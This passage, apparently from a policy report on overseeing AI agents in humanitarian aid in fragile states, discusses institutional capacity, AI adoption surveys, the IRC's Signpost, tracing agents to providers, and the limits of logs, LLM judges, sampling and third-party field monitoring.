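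Relying on substitutes for the state may also keep it weak over time. Spruk (2026), in *Statehood Without Capacity*, offers a theory of how a country can get stuck with international recognition and very little capacity. Local elites may profit from running their own territories and not want a stronger central government, and transfers from outside can help keep that arrangement stable. If the theory is right, a funder that audits every AI agent itself could weaken the case for the ministry ever hiring its own auditor. This is only a model of what could happen, though, and people who need food now cannot wait for the ministry to build its capacity.

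### Oversight tasks by complexity

The table below applies Krasner and Risse's two counts to the oversight of AI agents. They did not write about AI, so the table's predictions are inferences, and nobody has tested them on AI. The last column assumes that the relevant people accept the overseer.

| Oversight task | Interventions | Organisations to coordinate | Closest service | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
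| The provider closes a deployer's account | One | One | A one-off vaccination | Can succeed even where the state is absent |
| A funder or its contractor monitors an agent's records | One, repeated for as long as the agent runs | One, once it has access | Tuberculosis treatment | Can succeed with steady funding and access |
| An auditor examines an agent | Several | Two or three: the auditor, the deployer and perhaps the provider | None of the cases above | Depends on a firm agreement about access |
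| Someone investigates a harm and obtains a remedy | Many | Many: the person harmed, the deployer, the provider, the funder and a body that can order or pay for the remedy | AIDS treatment, or lasting water and sanitation | Likely to fail without strong institutions |

In the district, the provider could close the agency's account this afternoon, but getting one family its missed rations would take much longer. Somebody would have to take the woman's complaint, obtain the agent's log, compare it with her message, persuade the agency that the agent was at fault, restore the household to the register and arrange a late delivery through the armed group's checkpoint. Any of these steps could fail even if the others succeeded.

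If the inference is correct, the forms of oversight that are easiest to carry out in weak states also do the least for people an agent has already harmed. Closing the account would stop the error from recurring but would not replace the rations already missed.

### Where oversight differs from bednets

A serious objection to the comparison is that oversight burdens someone who may be able to resist it, while almost everyone gains from a bednet and a local commander has little reason to stop families from using one. A deployer can delay an audit, hand over incomplete logs or ask a friendly minister to object. A task might therefore be simple by both of Krasner and Risse's criteria and still fail because one powerful party wants it to.

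The EU's anti-corruption programmes in the southern Caucasus are a closer match than the health studies, because the officials who had to carry out the reforms could lose by them. In Georgia, the public had mobilised against corruption and Mikheil Saakashvili had made fighting it central to his appeal to voters, so political leaders had good reason to carry out the reforms. Armenia's leaders faced no such public pressure and had no incentive to fight corruption seriously. The EU's efforts failed there and in Azerbaijan.

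Krasner and Risse attribute the difference to legitimacy, meaning that the EU's norms matched local beliefs better in Georgia than elsewhere. The cases also fit another explanation, that Georgian leaders complied because refusing would have hurt them. If legitimacy matters more, an overseer of AI agents should concentrate on winning acceptance. But if pressure matters more, the families' acceptance will achieve little until somebody can penalize the deployer for refusing.

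Contracts can partly get around the problem. Krasner and Risse argue that people sign a voluntary agreement only if they expect to be better off, so those who sign accept it to some degree. A funder could make access to an AI agent's logs a condition of a grant, and the agency receiving it would tolerate inspections to get the money. This would not work with a deployer that doesn't want anything the overseer controls.

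Börzel's work suggests that oversight may in one respect be easier than running a service. Companies are more willing to reduce the harm they cause than to provide public goods, because it usually costs them much less. Correcting an agent that misreads messages about absent relatives, for example, is cheaper than feeding a district. But Börzel also finds a role for the threat of state intervention in quality control, which includes checking whom a private service leaves out and whether it harms anyone else. Pressure from markets and communities may improve a service once a company has decided to provide it, so there is reason to expect some success in overseeing aid agencies and well-known providers. Such pressure is less likely to work on a deployer that cares about neither its reputation nor local opinion.

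Counting steps also leaves out what the overseer has to know. A vaccinator can treat every child in the queue without checking whether any of them has done wrong. A provider that closes an account needs to know which deployer runs the agent, what the agent did and whether closing the account will make things worse. Someone therefore has to do part of the investigation in the table's last row before the provider can sensibly take the single step in the first row. If the provider acted on suspicion instead, oversight would be simple but often wrong. Deployers can also react in ways that mosquitoes cannot, for example by opening an account with another provider.

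Another objection, to the first question in the tree, is that the reasoning behind it may be circular. Krasner and Risse say that efforts need legitimacy to succeed, but output legitimacy comes from good results. If a researcher sees a successful programme and infers that people must have accepted it, the theory can never be proved wrong. Krasner and Risse anticipated this and gave two answers. Acceptance can begin with the expectation of good results, or with trust in an outsider's knowledge. Early results can then increase acceptance, which makes later results more likely. Both answers put acceptance and results in a definite order, which removes the circularity in principle. In practice, researchers would have to measure acceptance before the results came in, because judgements made once everyone knows which programmes failed are much less convincing.

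Later research also casts doubt on whether good results lead to acceptance. McLoughlin, in *When Does Service Delivery Improve the Legitimacy of a Fragile or Conflict-Affected State?*, argues that better services do not automatically make people regard a state as more legitimate. The effect depends largely on what people expect from the state, whether they think it distributes services fairly, and how easily they can tell who deserves credit or blame.

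The overseer of an AI agent starts at a disadvantage in getting credit for good work. A family that stays on the food list because an auditor caught an error will never know about the error. Monitors could do excellent work for years and remain unknown to the people they protect. Someone who answers complaints has a better chance of earning acceptance, since a woman who complained that her household had been dropped would at least see it return to the list.

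An overseer also cannot safely rely on what people say about a service. In Lee and colleagues' working paper, statehood predicted opinions better than it predicted conditions. People in countries with better bureaucracies were more satisfied with their health care, although the link between bureaucracy and child deaths was weak and unstable. Similarly, a survey asking families whether they are happy with the agent might measure their opinion of the aid agency. Somebody would have to check the records to find out whether they are right.

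The cases behind the tree may also make outside help look more effective than it is, because researchers can study only efforts that got far enough to leave a trace. This concern is only partly fair, since Krasner and Risse discuss many failures, including state-building in Iraq and Afghanistan and the programmes in Armenia and Puntland, and Beisheim and colleagues compared projects that worked with others that did not. But a programme that never found a funder, or never got permission to enter a district, is unlikely to appear in such a collection. The cases that illustrate the tree are also the ones that suggested it, and Krasner and Risse concede that they do not have "a complete and empirically tested theory".

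The table's order of difficulty is therefore more reliable than any single prediction in it. Coordinating five organisations is harder than coordinating one in almost any setting, whatever role legitimacy plays. The existing cases are not enough to predict whether a particular audit will succeed in a particular district. To test such predictions, researchers would need to follow several kinds of oversight in the same places, record beforehand who accepts the overseer and who stands to lose, and count even the attempts that collapse in the first week.

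## Finding which agents are in use and who could stop them

Somebody has to know that an agent exists before a provider can close its account or a funder can check its records. Registration schemes like the EU's are supposed to give an authority this information. In areas of limited statehood, even the organisations that use agents often lack a full list of them.

### What aid workers report

The best evidence on use comes from *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's briefing on a survey it ran in January 2026 with Data Friendly Space, a humanitarian data organisation. The survey received 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries. Of the respondents, 29.8% said they used AI agents, while 23.3% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. Another 16% said a policy was in preparation, and 45% said there was none.

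Local organisations had the highest rate of daily AI use, but only 13% of respondents who worked for one reported a policy, compared with 31% in international charities and 39% in UN agencies. Nearly half of the survey's respondents worked in Sub-Saharan Africa, and 60% of respondents in Sudan used AI tools every day.

Respondents selected themselves, and people who already use AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true rate of use may be lower. The percentages are of people, not organisations, so a hundred respondents from one UN agency could all be reporting the same policy. The academy defined agents broadly, as technology that takes actions on behalf of users. It did not ask about them in its 2025 survey, so these data can't show how fast their use is growing.

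An aid worker using an agent also differs greatly from an agency offering one to the public. Most respondents used AI for tasks such as writing, translation and research. But private use can still affect people's records. In the district with the faulty food register, a field officer might ask an agent to tidy a spreadsheet of new arrivals. If a colleague then loads the spreadsheet into the register, any mistakes in it enter the register too. The agency could still tell the ministry in good faith that it runs only one agent. The survey suggests that this gap between staff use and official use is common, since 95.3% of respondents had used AI tools for work but only 9% said their organisation had integrated AI widely.

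### Signpost

The IRC's information service, Signpost, is the best-documented case of agents dealing directly with people in crisis. People contact it to ask where to find shelter, food or medical care. For years, a caseworker answered each question.

The first AI version helped those caseworkers write answers. It looked up relevant passages in Signpost's articles and sent them to a language model with the question and standing instructions. Signpost had written 166 of these instructions by 2024. The model was supposed to rely on material that staff had checked.

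Jeannie Annan, who leads the IRC's research and innovation, reports in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (2026) that the IRC tested this assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Moderators and protection officers judged whether each answer was safe, centred on the client and "trauma-informed". The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Nearly a quarter of answers still failed, so the IRC kept its human review of every answer, and the most sensitive questions never reached the model.

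The 77% pass rate is based on Signpost's standards for trauma-informed, client-centred and safe answers, not on a separate measure of accuracy. A trauma-informed answer uses supportive language that suits the person's situation, and a client-centred answer is clear and tailored to the question. A safe answer protects confidentiality, avoids stereotypes and refers the person to an expert when necessary. The team considered scoring accuracy separately but decided that these standards covered some of it. An answer could therefore, in principle, score well and still give a clinic's old address. The standards would also be little help in checking the agent in the district, where the main question is whether it changed the right record.

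The team added a fourth standard, on managing expectations, after protection officers noticed that the chatbot was telling people what to do in an authoritative tone. An outside engineer might easily have missed this, so people who know the work need to help decide what to test.

In July 2026 the IRC began a pilot in Mexico in which an agent answers many people directly. Cisco, a technology company that has supported Signpost since its earliest days, describes the pilot in *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026). Messages arrive in a shared queue, where the agent identifies the topic and assesses the risk. It may answer, answer and ask a caseworker to review the conversation later, or leave a sensitive case entirely to a person. Most people now get a first reply in under 10 seconds. Before the pilot, staff took hours or even days to answer all the messages.

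The change gives the agent part of the caseworkers' job of deciding what is urgent. If it mistakes a message from someone in danger for a routine question, a caseworker may see the message too late. Cisco also reports that a family newly arrived in Mexico City used the agent's information to reach a shelter the same day. That is a benefit, but an overseer would also need to know how often the agent misjudges risk.

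Even with a project this open, it is hard to say how many people its agents have served. Annan reports that Signpost has reached 20 million people, nearly 591,000 of them through one-to-one guidance from moderators, but much of that work predates the agents. On its project page, *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, data.org, which helped fund the AI work, reports that this work has served 9,202 people and lists pilots in six countries, including Libya. The International Rescue Committee itself counts eight countries. Estimates for the whole service also vary. Cisco gives more than 20 countries and 12 languages, while the International Rescue Committee gives nearly 30 countries and more than 25 languages. These figures may come from different dates or use different definitions, but an overseer who used the 20 million to measure the agents' reach would greatly overstate it.

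Local charities can also use Signpost to build agents without writing code. Most of its code is public, under a licence that allows others to reuse it (Coppi, 2026, *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*). A single register entry for Signpost could therefore cover many agents run by different organisations, and might miss independent copies altogether.

### Schools, health and food aid

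Other well-documented projects in weak states mostly use AI to advise people. The IRC's teaching chatbot in north-eastern Nigeria, aprendIA, has grown from about 400 teachers to 4,700, and the IRC expected it to have more than 22,000 users by the end of 2026. It offers short courses and classroom advice, which teachers can ignore.

In October 2026 the International Rescue Committee was preparing to pilot a system in Somalia that uses AI and satellite images to find children missing from census records, so that health workers can vaccinate them. The system would also change delivery routes as conditions change, so the risk depends on whether health workers must approve each new route.

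Some AI projects sound more autonomous than they are. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) reports that the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, plans trials in Uganda in 2028 of an AI-equipped truck for dangerous terrain. A person in a control room will steer it on the riskiest part of the journey. The article also covers the UN refugee agency's new legal assistant, which helps refugees' lawyers find the rights available in a particular country.

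The operators of these projects do not describe any AI system that, like the agent in the district, changes people's entitlements without human approval. Public descriptions alone cannot show whether agencies are avoiding such uses or are less keen to publicise them.

### AI that arrives without a decision

Announced projects also leave out AI that comes with other software. Giulio Coppi, who wrote the procurement report for Access Now, a digital rights organisation, found that AI often enters aid organisations through updates and add-ons to products they already use. Coppi based the report on 70 interviews, two workshops and a review of documents.

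The agency in the district, for example, might have bought its case-management software years ago. A new version could add an assistant that sorts incoming messages, perhaps switched on by default, without the agency announcing a project or signing a new contract. Smaller organisations often depend on free licences for cloud and AI services, which a search of the accounts may miss because there may be no purchase order.

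Asking staff whether they use AI will also miss much of it. Staff will probably mention a chatbot, but Coppi describes AI features that users may not know about in data-management software, and AI processes in cloud systems that are several layers of software away from users.

An update can change a product so much that earlier checks no longer apply. The chatbot Tessa began as Karim, a prototype with prewritten answers meant to support displaced young people in Lebanon. Its maker, now called Cass, renamed it and supplied it to an eating disorders association in the United States. Cass then upgraded Tessa to generate new answers, some of them potentially harmful, and the association took it down in 2023. Cass maintains that the contract allowed the upgrade, while the association's leaders say nobody told them about it and they would have refused. Tessa was not an agent, but an update could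 just as easily give an agent permission to edit records it could previously only read.

Contracts and risk assessments ought to catch such changes, but experts who had worked on technology partnerships told Coppi that the assessments often felt like box-ticking. Each partner trusted the other to have done the work, and nobody was responsible for checking that an assessment existed or was any good. Even large aid organisations had trouble managing risks from upgrades, often because of contract terms and non-disclosure agreements.

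Interviews show that these things happen but not how often, and Access Now campaigns on the issues it studies. Coppi also reports that most systems in the study were still pilots and that aid organisations preferred narrow tools to general ones. Most likely, then, a fairly small number of agents serve the public, and there are many more AI features that nobody has listed.

### What the products reveal

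An overseer who knows which product an organisation uses will still find it hard to learn how safe that product is. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no public information on testing by outsiders.

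A blank entry means the researchers found nothing, but the company may have done tests it did not publish. The figures also describe general-purpose products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Signpost, a specialised service, publishes more about its testing than many of those products' developers do.

Watching for agents online is also an unreliable way to find them. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Six products make their web traffic look like an ordinary Chrome browser's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. A ministry that put its benefit forms online might therefore be unable to tell an agent from a citizen.

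However, nearly all 30 agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Tracing an unfamiliar agent therefore has a good chance of leading to one of these companies, each of which could cut off many agents. A ministry with no power over a foreign contractor might find it easier to persuade the contractor's model supplier. Signpost fits this pattern, since data.org lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among Signpost's partners. This concentration is also risky because a fault or outage at one company could disrupt many services at once.

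The companies' leverage has limits. Nine of the products let customers choose among providers, so a deployer that lost access to one model might switch to another. Organisations can also run models themselves, and may have good reasons to, such as poor internet connections or patients' privacy. Coppi reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross is exploring open-weight models to support medical diagnosis where resources are scarce, and that the Lebanese Red Cross has an AI assistant that works offline. A model's developer generally cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's computer, whether it belongs to a hospital or an armed group.

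### Tracing an agent from the service to the companies behind it

An overseer without a register can start with the services people use and work back to the organisations behind them. The procedure below is inferred from the evidence on how AI enters these services, and nobody has tested it in the field.

1. **List the services people depend on**, such as food, cash, health care, schooling and identity papers. Ask users and front-line staff how requests arrive and who answers them. If replies that took days now take seconds, as in Mexico, software is probably writing them.
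2. **Find the software that handles requests and records.** Include tools that staff use on their own phones, and promise that nobody will lose a job for admitting to one. Ask what each tool can change, who must approve the change and what the last update added. Coppi advises aid organisations to treat any outside digital system as possibly containing algorithms.
3. **Trace the organisations behind each agent.** These are the deployer, the provider, the host whose servers run the software, the messaging platform, the telecoms operator, the funder, the ministry and any armed group that controls access. Contracts, invoices and grant agreements will name many of them.
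4. **Ask three questions about each organisation.** Can it see what the agent does? Can it stop the agent? Can anyone hold the organisation to account for what it does, or fails to do?
5. **Update the answers** whenever the software, the funding or control of the territory changes.

The table below gives plausible answers for the district if the agency rents cloud servers, uses a commercial messaging app and reaches families through a national mobile network. Contracts and technical settings could change several entries.

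| Organisation | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid agency (deployer) | The woman's message, the agent's actions, and the household's record before and after the edit | The agent alone, by pausing it or removing its permission to edit | The funder, through the grant; the ministry, in law more than in practice |
| Provider | Requests to the model and its replies, as far as the contract allows; not conditions in the village | The agency's account, including any other agents that depend on it | Its home government; the agency, through the contract |
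| Host | Server activity and perhaps stored data; no reason to examine one household | The servers, possibly including the food register | Its home government; the agency, through the contract |
| Messaging platform | Activity on the agency's account; access to message content depends on the service | The agency's account, cutting off every family that uses it | Its home government; the agency, to the extent that the contract allows |
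| Telecoms operator | Connections and data use; not edits to the register | Mobile service in the area, for everyone | The national regulator, where it can enforce a licence |
| Funder | Whatever the agency reports | Future payments, and with them perhaps the whole programme | Its own parliament, auditors and voters |
| Ministry | Whatever the agency chooses to share | In law, the agency's permission to work; in practice, perhaps nothing in the village | Courts and citizens, where these have any power over it |
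| Armed group | Vehicles and deliveries at its checkpoints; not the agent's records | The whole food distribution, by closing the road | Perhaps its backers or local leaders, but nobody reliably |

Only the agency can both see the error and stop the agent without interrupting other services. It also has the most to lose from admitting the mistake. The other organisations have cruder options, some of which would hurt the families more than the faulty agent does. For instance, if the operator cut mobile service, people could not report that their food had stopped.

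A company may also be able to stop an activity without knowing about it. In 2025, journalists reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. According to Coppi, Microsoft disabled some of the military's cloud and AI services after an internal review confirmed the allegations. If Microsoft needed outsiders to point out a case that large, a hosting company is unlikely to notice that one household has disappeared from a food register.

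The funder's position is probably the easiest to improve, because the funder could make access to the agent's records a condition of its next grant. But it would still answer to people in another country. The families have no dependable way to hold any of the eight organisations to account.

### Mistakes in drawing up the list

The easiest mistake is to list only official projects. Coppi points to a public directory of humanitarian AI projects, most of them pilots, and a catalogue of predictive models. Both are useful starting points, but in the district a directory might include the agency's messaging agent and miss the assistant that came with an update, the field officer's spreadsheet tool and an agent used by a payment contractor. These missing systems could be riskier than the messaging agent because the agency might never have tested them.

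Names also cause confusion. According to the International Rescue Committee, Signpost is called Malomat in Libya, Kade Nafham in Sudan and Kibaru.info in Burkina Faso, so families in Libya who use the service every week might say they have never heard of Signpost. It would also be wrong to assume that every local version has an agent. In Libya, data.org lists an AI pilot, but the service in Sudan may not use AI to answer questions.

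Inspectors are scarce, and counting every use of AI as an agent would waste their time. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* reports AI use across 20 projects, but some of the IRC's AI work is analysing images or advising teachers. A useful list would record what each system can change, so that inspectors could start with those able to stop someone's food or treatment.

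An investigator who finds one provider may also need to look for others. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Signpost's 2024 pilot used a combination of large language models. Closing one account might disable part of such a service or merely redirect its questions to another company's model. The list should therefore include every model an agent can use and what happens when one becomes unavailable.

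A detailed list can be dangerous because it could show an armed group where an agency keeps its register of displaced families and which company could shut it down. Families need to know that an agent is handling their requests and where to report a mistake, but the overseer can keep server locations and the names of staff who control access in a separate, restricted file.

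## Monitoring agents in places the overseer cannot reach

An overseer who has traced an agent to the companies behind it still needs to know what the agent does day to day. Most oversight proposals, including the EU's AI Act, rely on logs for this. In the district with the faulty food register, the agency and its provider keep logs, software could review the agent's conversations, and people could visit the village. Each of these sources misses things that another would catch.

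### What logs leave out

Neither the agency's log nor the provider's would record conditions in the village. Suppose the agent also sent cash. The agency's log could show that the agent paid the family $40 on Tuesday morning and that the payment system accepted the transfer. It could not show whether the family received the full $40, since a cousin might have the phone, or the trader who turns the credit into cash might keep part of it. The Counter Extremism Project's *Opaque Operations* cites a 2016 report by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, which documented third parties in Somalia taking up to 50% of cash transfers. In some cases the people taking the money worked for the charities delivering or overseeing the aid.

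Logs also have to reach the overseer, and even a government that pays for the work can wait a long time for information. Kaplan (2026), in *Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in Foreign Assistance*, gives examples from the inspector general's office at USAID, the US foreign aid agency, whose programmes have largely moved to the State Department. The office asked five UN agencies for information on ten matters, and the waits ranged from six months to more than two years. An agent that edits a register all day can do a lot of damage in six months. Some foreign charities refused to name people suspected of fraud, citing privacy laws. Kaplan was asking Congress to keep funding the office, so these may be some of its worst cases.

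### Food aid in Ethiopia

USAID's experience in Ethiopia shows the risk of a funder relying on reports from the organisations it pays. Between October 2021 and June 2023, it had 15 emergency food grants there, worth more than $1.4 billion, while fighting kept its staff out of parts of the country. *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025), an evaluation by USAID's Office of Inspector General, found that officials relied mainly on online meetings with the two main organisations distributing the food, the WFP and Catholic Relief Services, and did little to verify what they heard. One staff member said the meetings gave them "rose-colored glasses".

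Regular field visits to Ethiopia's northern Tigray region resumed in February 2023. In March, staff found that people were diverting American food aid on a large scale. Later visits found diversion in six of the country's 11 regions and one of its two self-governing cities. In June, USAID suspended food aid to the whole country until November, including aid to families who had still been receiving it.

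Reuters' *UN food agency failed to act as U.S. aid was looted* found that the WFP, one of USAID's main sources of information, had known for several years that food aid was being stolen in Ethiopia and had repeatedly failed to act. A Tigrayan official said that thieves took more than 7,000 tons of wheat, enough to feed over 450,000 people for a month.

USAID had no outside monitors checking food distribution in northern Ethiopia at the time, so the case is evidence against relying on a partner's reports, not against independent monitoring. An AI agent's log would be better evidence than an online meeting because it records each action as it happens. But the log would still come from the organisation being monitored, and it would not cover what happens to the food after the agency hands it over.

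More records might not have helped much either, because only three officials managed the 15 grants. One of them handled ten, worth nearly $1 billion, along with 30 grants for other kinds of aid. An official with that workload is not going to read an agent's conversations.

### Automated review of conversations

A common alternative is to have a second language model, known as a judge, read each transcript and assess whether the agent did anything wrong. In the woman's case, the chat alone would look like a polite exchange that ended well. If the judge also received the agent's edits, it might detect that she had written about one brother and the agent had marked the whole household as departed. It still could not check whether the register matched the situation in the village.

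National AI institutes and other public bodies have tested how well such judges work. *International joint testing exercise*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a joint effort by eight countries and the European Commission, the third in a series after rounds in November 2024 and February 2025. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks. The tests covered English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and human reviewers checked the verdicts.

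One judge disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases, and the other in about 28%. For most languages, the judges were more lenient than the reviewers because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. The participants concluded that such judges could roughly indicate an agent's safety but could not reliably replace human reviewers. They also recommended assessing both the steps an agent takes and the outcome.

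These percentages would not transfer directly to a food register. When a judge and a human reviewer disagree, the judge may have missed a harm or raised a false alarm, but sometimes the reviewer is wrong. Even in their best languages, the two agents tested behaved safely in only about 57% and 35% of tasks. A working aid service would probably have a much smaller share of harmful cases, which would change how often a judge is wrong. The participants called the results indicative because the dataset was small.

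Newer judges may well do better, but an agency working in Hausa or Somali, which the exercise did not cover, would still have to test how well its own judge handles the language. It could ask fluent speakers to assess a few hundred of the agent's conversations, then compare their verdicts with the judge's.

### How many conversations to read

People can also look for faults by reading a random sample. If a fault affects a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the reviewer needs the smallest *n* that satisfies:

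(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

A fault that affects 2% of conversations requires a sample of 149, and one that affects 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995. Dividing three by the rate gives nearly the same answers, 150 and 3,000. If each conversation takes ten minutes to check, the smaller sample takes about 25 hours and the larger one about 500, or three months of full-time work for one person.

A reviewer who reads 149 conversations and finds no faults can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 2%. The rate could still be 1%, which would mean 200 faulty conversations in a service with 20,000.

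The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who misses a quarter of them would spot a 2% fault in only 1.5% of conversations, and would need to read 199 conversations. Some faults, such as a payment that never reached the family, can't be found this way because they leave no trace in the conversation.

Sampling from all conversations is inefficient when the faults are concentrated in one group. Suppose 5% of conversations are in a minority language, and the agent gets one in five of those wrong but makes no mistakes in the rest. The overall fault rate is then 1%, and the reviewer needs 299 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a fault. If the reviewer samples only the minority language, 14 are enough. This is a good reason to sample separately by language and type of request. In the district, the agency should start with requests that ended with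 a household losing something.

### Why most alarms can be false

Sampling may still be necessary even though a judge can read every conversation. Suppose an agent has 20,000 conversations, 1% of them harmful, and the judge catches 75% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 25% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented and do not come from the nine-language tests.

The judge flags 150 of the 200 harmful conversations and 4,950 of the 19,800 harmless ones. Staff therefore receive 5,100 flags, of which one in 34 is correct. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take 850 hours and would still miss the 50 harmful conversations among the 14,900 that the judge passed.

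The table compares this judge with three others, also invented, reviewing the same conversations.

| Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Total flags | Correct flags | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 5,100 | 150 (3%) | 50 |
| 100% | 25% | 5,150 | 200 (4%) | 0 |
| 75% | 1% | 348 | 150 (43%) | 50 |
| 50% | 5% | 1,090 | 100 (9%) | 100 |

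Catching every harmful conversation would barely improve the list, but cutting false alarms would make it much more useful, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. The judge in the last row is more lenient, as the judges in the nine-language tests tended to be. It gives staff a shorter list but misses half of the harmful conversations, so an agency could mistake the short list for evidence that the agent is safe.

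Even the first judge helps staff decide what to read first, since one in 34 of the conversations it flagged is harmful, compared with one in 100 overall. But staff should also read a random sample of the conversations it passed. They would need to read about 890 of those for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 harmful ones it missed.

### People on the ground

Somebody has to visit a village to find out whether food arrived there. When an organisation cannot send its own staff, it may pay an outside organisation to check, which is called *third-party monitoring*.

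The Secure Access in Volatile Environments research programme studied third-party monitoring in Afghanistan, Somalia and Syria. For *The use of third-party monitoring in insecure contexts* (Sagmeister, Steets and colleagues, 2016), researchers held 59 interviews in Afghanistan and in Turkey, where many agencies working in Syria were based. They spoke to 34 agencies that used outside monitors, 15 organisations that supplied them and four donors. The findings on Somalia come mainly from documents. The study is good evidence of how buyers and sellers experienced monitoring, but the researchers did not independently check whether the monitors' reports were accurate.

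Agencies found monitors most useful for checking things they could count or see, such as how much food a project distributed, who received it and whether a building existed. Monitors could often visit more frequently than agency staff and attract less attention. They could also ask whether the aid had helped. One UN agency whose monitors asked this learned of unexpected local tensions and adjusted its programme.

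The quality of the information varied. Most agencies in Afghanistan rated its credibility between 5 and 7 out of 10, and almost all had often found irregularities, such as data from places the monitors had not visited. Some agencies therefore checked on the monitors, for example by asking for photographs stamped with the time and location. The WFP, which had 143 outside monitors in Afghanistan at its peak in 2012, used random checks to confirm that they had gone where they were sent.

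Monitors with both good access and independence are hard to find. The people who can travel most freely in an area often belong to its local networks, and Sagmeister and colleagues found some indications that such monitors are less likely to report corruption, possibly because they fear losing their access or being attacked. In Syria, one charity's own monitors became biased as they grew closer to the bakery owners who received its flour. Monitoring firms had an incentive to exaggerate where they could go, and some turned out to be afraid to enter areas held by the Taliban or Islamic State.

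Field monitors had good reason to be afraid, because all but one of the monitoring organisations interviewed had had field workers kidnapped, killed or threatened with either. Most field staff reportedly received no security training, and only one commissioning agency had formally taken responsibility for the safety of monitoring trips. Competition for contracts made it hard to refuse work, and one interviewee said, "We never say, 'No, it is too dangerous'."

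Monitors can be in danger because of the information they collect. SIGAR's *A Broken Aid System* (2025), a report by the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, describes an employee of an Afghan charity who documented food deliveries to a Taliban training camp. The Taliban captured him, but he escaped and spoke to SIGAR while on the run. SIGAR later heard that the Taliban had caught and killed him, but could not confirm it. A Taliban spokesman denied the report's allegations of diversion, according to Reuters' *Taliban use force to divert international aid, US watchdog says* (2025). An overseer who sends a local person to check an AI agent's work may be asking them to take a similar risk.

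Sagmeister and colleagues advise agencies to do as much of their own monitoring as possible. Outside monitors should be a last resort or supplement the agency's own checks, and local people should also have a way to give feedback. Otherwise, agencies may come to depend on outside monitors, keep using them after their own staff could safely return, and lose the ability to do the work themselves.

### What happens to the findings

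More recent investigations suggest that the organisations paying for monitoring are often as much of a problem as the monitors. Kaplan reports three cases. In Somalia, USAID had no standard process for dealing with monitors' recommendations, so it missed chances to improve its programmes. At a warehouse of emergency supplies in Dubai, the agency did not enforce its contract with outside inspectors and could not be sure that the goods remained usable. In Ukraine, contractors hired to help oversee $26 billion in support for the government delivered some reports late and others not at all.

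In announcing its wider *Review of Key Lessons from USAID Third-Party Monitoring Practices*, USAID OIG says that monitors can help track and verify results, but that its past work found shortcomings in managing their contracts and using them to prevent diversion. This largely agrees with what Sagmeister and colleagues heard from agencies ten years earlier. But inspectors general look for problems, so their reports do not show how often monitoring works well.

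Hiring monitors can also take too long. USAID estimated that it needed three to nine months to plan for a third-party monitor and up to 18 more to award the contract. In that time, an aid agency could change its AI agent's model, tools and permissions several times. A contract for monitoring an agent would therefore have to let the payer change what the monitors check without repeating the procurement process.

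Monitoring can also end suddenly. When the US government cancelled its aid projects in Afghanistan in 2025, it cancelled third-party monitoring contracts as well, according to USAID OIG's *Operation Enduring Sentinel Lead Inspector General Quarterly Report to Congress*. If the district's food programme had several funders and the one paying the monitors left, the agent could keep running with nobody in the village to check its work.

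SIGAR interviewed almost 90 people, most of whom wanted to remain anonymous, and concluded that aid organisations had an incentive to hide the diversion of aid to keep their funding and access. The UN acknowledged attempts at interference by the Taliban but said it had "robust safeguards", as The Express Tribune (2025) reported. SIGAR's interviews suggest that the aid agency in the district should not be the only one choosing the monitors and reading their reports, though they do not show how much aid went missing.

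Information from outside the programme can help. In Kenya, the inspector general's office investigated theft from US-funded health programmes. Kaplan says that without confidential tips from people outside the government, much of it would have gone undetected despite official reviews and assessments. In Ethiopia, after reports that somebody was selling American therapeutic food, the office searched public shopping sites, which it could do without sending anyone through a checkpoint. It found 25 listings that appeared to offer the food, according to USAID OIG's *U.S.-Funded Food Commodities Diverted to Online Marketplace in Ethiopia*, though it could not verify how much food was for sale or whether the food was genuine.

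### Photographing the vote in Afghanistan

An experiment in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election found that a photograph could discourage fraud. After counting the votes, officials posted each tally outside the polling centre and sent a copy to a provincial office. Adding up the results took about a month, and in that time a well-connected candidate could have someone change the numbers.

In *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, Callen and Long (2015) had a team photograph the posted tallies the morning after the vote, then compared the photographs with the results the election commission published online. The numbers should have been identical, but they differed at 78% of the polling locations where a comparison was possible.

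To test whether the photographs could also prevent fraud, Callen and Long chose 471 polling centres. On election day, their staff delivered letters to the managers of 238 randomly selected centres. The letter explained that researchers would photograph the tally the next day and look for changes. The team also photographed tallies at the other centres, but did not warn their managers.

The letter cut the rate at which candidates' representatives stole or damaged election materials from 18.9% to 8.1%. Votes for politically powerful candidates fell by roughly a quarter, from about 21 to about 15 per polling location. The drop in votes alone does not prove that fraud fell, but the letters went out at random, and the photographs also showed less tampering in favour of candidates connected to the provincial officials.

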